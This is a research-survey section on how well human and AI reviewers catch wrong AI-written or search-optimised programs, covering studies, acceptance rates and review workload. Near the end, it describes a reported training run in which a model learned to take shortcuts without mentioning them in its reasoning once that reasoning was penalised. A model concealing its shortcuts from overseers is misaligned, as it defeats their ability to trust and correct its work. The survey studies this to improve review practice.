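Engineers can use comparison, proof and gradual release without understanding the winning program. Reading the code adds a check on requirements that nobody wrote into the evaluator. A reviewer who knows the customer records may think of the two Smiths, and one who recognises quicksort may think of sorted lists. Reviewers can also judge how hard the program will be to change later, and may notice that the score itself was wrong, as the outside reader of Sakana AI's kernels did.

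Some of these checks depend on knowledge that isn't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment with five functions that each broke an industry convention. One divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days instead of the actual number of days. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of these bugs, depending on how specialised the convention was. Another function estimated an interest rate between two known rates with a straight line instead of a curve. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the function correct. The experiment included no human reviewers, but a person who works with interest rates would at least know which method to expect.

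### How many faults reviewers find

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. Reviewers working without help found a median of 50% of the problems. This figure is only a rough guide to how many wrong programs a reviewer would catch, because the programs were not AI-written and most of the problems made the code harder to maintain rather than causing wrong answers.

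In another condition, the developers started from a review by GPT-4, which on average mentioned 42% of the planted problems. The developers' median was again 50%. They would have reached about 71% if they had also found half of the problems GPT-4 missed. They kept 89% of GPT-4's points and mostly commented on the lines it had picked out. They reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were minor, and they saved no time.

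In a third condition, the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted problem and presented it as automatically generated. The reviewers who received it typically reported all the problems, but they too saved no time, because they had to check each point against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the person has finished reviewing, so that it can't narrow the person's search.

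Reviewers also do worse on complex code. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a change with a suggested revision that was correct for some of them and wrong for others. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. This matters for evolved programs, which can be long and unusual.

### Whether people trust AI-written code too readily

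Developers say they are more careful with AI-written code than with human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Of these, 61.1% said they wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Respondents also relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes and more on working through critical cases themselves.

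Experiments give less reason for confidence. The experiment with 385 participants also varied whether the revision was labeled as human or AI, and the label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. These results don't strictly conflict with the survey's, because participants judged a single revision while the survey asked about whole changes, but the survey recorded only what people said they do.

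Smaller experiments summarised by Rahman and colleagues had mixed results. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. Tang and colleagues asked 28 students to check and repair AI-written code. The students checked more and made better repairs when they were told where it came from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that being told also increased their mental workload, and that the experiment used short pieces of code in a laboratory. Labelling code as AI-written may help most when reviewers have time to act on the label.

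### Choosing among variants by judging tests

A search can give an engineer several good candidates, but people are not very good at picking the right program from a set. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes an experiment in which 15 people each completed three short Python tasks. For each task, the researchers prepared five programs, one correct and four with faults that GPT-3.5 had introduced. Participants could run the programs and had up to 15 minutes to say which one, if any, was correct.

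On one task, each participant saw all five programs straight away. On the other two, they first used a tool called TiCoder to answer questions about two tests. TiCoder then removed every program that conflicted with their answers.

| What participants did first | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Said whether each test should pass | 84% | 284 seconds |
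| Wrote the expected output for each test | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the improvement to 84% was statistically significant. TiCoder usually left three or four programs, so someone guessing among them would be right at most 33% of the time, up from 20%. The actual gain was larger, which suggests the tests also helped people understand the task. Participants who saw no tests struggled even to ask about an unclear description until they made up their own example.

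People can also make mistakes when they review tests. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. If the tool had proposed 3 instead, some of the people who approved 0 might well have approved it. A wrong judgement can make TiCoder discard the only correct program.

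A later paper, *Intent Formalization* (2026), describes the participants as 15 professional developers, but more than half of the people on the original list came from academia. With so few people and such short functions, the exact percentages may not apply to other work. The method still suits a search well, because software can find the inputs on which the leading candidates differ. If half of the top sorting functions return the Smiths in one order and half in the other, a person who knows the records can say which order is right without reading any of the functions.

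### Patches that pass the tests and fail with the maintainers

METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

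The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the issue or broke something else, so they were false positives that stronger tests could in principle catch. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they had one attempt each, while human developers normally revise their patches after comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

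The 68% approval rate means that reviewers rejected nearly a third of the fixes their own projects had accepted, though they usually considered those fixes close to acceptable. A single reviewer's rejection is therefore weak evidence that a program is wrong, and the reason for the rejection matters more than the rejection itself.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades code partly by maintainers' standards. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the grading combines held-out tests with a list of criteria written by the maintainer, such as whether the patch follows the project's conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable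 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison.

This score isn't comparable with METR's result, although both are close to a half. FrontierCode's tasks are harder, and its score also counts patches that fail the tests. The maintainers write their criteria in advance instead of judging each patch. This makes the grading more consistent, but it can miss a fault nobody expected. An engineer could put similar criteria into a search's evaluator, but the search would then fit programs to the criteria, so a person would still have to read the winning program.

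### Twice as many changes to review

Reviewers have had more code to read since AI began writing much of it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged changes per engineer. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes, they found that output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026, when about 90% of changes carried the company's label for AI-written code.

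The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of changes also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, about nine times as many changes had no human review. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Most of the extra work for reviewers was approving changes without comment. These approvals roughly doubled for the typical reviewer, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Some of the approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the data can't separate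 these from approvals at a glance.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up.

One problem is that the share of changes that are reverted can fall while the number of faulty changes rises. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all changes rose to 1.8 times theirs. A developer who used to make 100 changes with 2 reverts would now make 180 with 2.8, so the share would fall from 2% to about 1.6%.

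A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and undo that change instead of correcting it. A company might never notice a subtle fault, or a developer might fix it in a separate change. Code that is correct but hard to maintain doesn't cause a revert.

Bug fixes per developer grew faster than other work, by 2.6 times. The researchers could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but many faults take longer to appear. The AI reviewers may also have caught some faults that people used to catch.

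The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller changes. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written changes in a large data set of public GitHub projects received no review, and that AI agents did much of the review of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a smaller gap in AI developers' public projects, where the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

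### Review by a second model

The company that He and colleagues studied now relies heavily on AI reviewers. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how well such reviewers catch wrong programs that have already passed tests. They collected 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python web framework, that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They then applied stricter tests, checked the results by hand, and classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

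Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project, run commands and write their own tests. Costs in the table are averages over all three settings.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
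| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

The reviewers rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. Shen and colleagues report that 16.7% of Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones, so 167 of every 1,000 passing patches would be wrong. A reviewer that accepts 45% of the wrong patches and 91% of the correct ones would let through 75 wrong and about 760 correct, so 9% of the accepted patches would be wrong. Review would nearly halve the share of wrong patches for a few cents per patch, but 9% is still far too high for a program that a company needs to be correct.

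The reviewers may have done better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting the patch could have been reasonable. Without those patches, the data no longer support the study's finding that higher effort catches more wrong patches. Two of the three researchers also work for a company whose software uses AI review to approve changes, although their results do not favour such review.

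In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in open-source projects back to the changes that introduced them, then tested whether AI reviewers could find the bugs in those changes. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its five most serious comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

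The same reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging the change, and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards. The second figure is more useful because those bugs had got past whatever review the project did at the time. An AI reviewer can therefore help even where people already review the code. However, neither figure measures how many of the reviewer's other comments were false alarms.

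AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on private projects at a large company, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project. They also did worse on large changes. They spent most of their time reading and rarely ran the code. The best model ran it in fewer than one step in ten. Prompts that encouraged the reviewer to explore the project improved results by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Using several reviewing agents improved results by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

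Acting on a review can also introduce faults. In Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third made the requested changes. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the review and revision made no statistically significant difference to the average score, although the reviewer raised legitimate problems. Editing the winning variant produces a new program, so an engineer has to repeat the correctness checks and timings.

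### Smaller changes, simpler programs and explanations

AI reviewers struggle with large changes and people struggle with complex code, which suggests giving reviewers less to read at once. This was practical for VieCut, where a person read 23 separate changes instead of a whole new program. However, the evidence compares different pieces of code. Reading changes separately may also make it harder to see a fault that depends on two of them together.

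If a search returns one large rewrite, an engineer can try to simplify it before anyone reviews it. Software can delete one piece of the winning program at a time, run the evaluator again and keep each deletion that doesn't lower the score or make the program incorrect. An engineer can also ask a model for a shorter program that does the same thing. Either way, the simplified version may lack code for a rare case that the evaluator never tests, so the engineer should compare it with the original on many new inputs. None of the studies in this section measured whether simplifying a program helps reviewers find more faults.

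In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents had used AI to understand a change or guide their review. An AI explanation can point a reader to the important lines, but it can also mislead. Yang and colleagues found cases where AI reviewers missed a bug because they relied on an inaccurate description or code comment, and people may make the same mistake.

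Fuller explanations can raise trust without improving decisions. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports an online experiment with 34 participants, who trusted an AI reviewer more when it gave more detailed explanations. Their trust was unrelated to whether they followed its advice to accept or reject a change.

A model may also leave out information a reviewer needs. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

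That result concerns reasoning during training, not explanations written for a reviewer. But it does show that an explanation that mentions no problems is poor evidence that the program has none. An explanation that does mention a problem is much more useful. If a comment in the eight-item sorter mentions that the code assumes short lists, the reviewer knows what to test. A search that discards candidates because their comments mention a shortcut might favour candidates that take the same shortcut without mentioning it, so it's safer to reject any candidate that takes the shortcut, whether or not its comments mention it.

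An engineer can treat each statement in an explanation as something to test. They can check "keeps equal items in their original order" by sorting a list with two people named Smith by surname, and "never reads past the end of the list" by trying an empty list. The explanation then helps even if it is wrong, because a failed test exposes the mistake.

### Programs from a long search

All of these experiments used ordinary code, written by people or by AI models without a long search for the best score. No controlled study appears to have tested how well people review search-optimised programs. The nearest evidence is qualitative. For example, Bäuerle and colleagues found that mathematicians mostly judged progress without reading the programs.

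Reviewers may well do worse on programs selected by an automated evaluator than on ordinary AI-written code. The evaluator rejects variants with the faults that the engineer who wrote it thought of, so any fault left in the selected program is one that engineer missed. If the same engineer reviews the program, they may miss the fault again. A colleague who hasn't seen the evaluator is more likely to ask a different question, such as what happens when a program tested on eight numbers receives a ninth.

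On the other hand, workload should be less of a problem. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied each produced about 44 changes a month, while a search that runs for several days produces one program that matters. A company that has paid for the search can usually spare an engineer for a day to read the program carefully, and it can keep using the old one in the meantime.

Review becomes less reliable when an engineer works down a ranked list and takes the first program that a reviewer accepts. Suppose the top five programs are all wrong and the reviewer accepts 45% of wrong programs, as Claude Opus 5.5 did at high effort. If its verdicts are independent, it will accept at least one of the five about 95% of the time. Copies of one crude exploit would probably all get the same verdict, but if the faults are different and subtler, the reviewer has several chances to make a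 mistake.

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors the same way it would measure its tests, by using wrong programs left over from earlier searches, mixed with correct ones. The estimate will be rough, because if reviewers catch 10 out of 20 wrong programs, their true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. But it would be based on the company's own code and kind of search, unlike the results of the published experiments.
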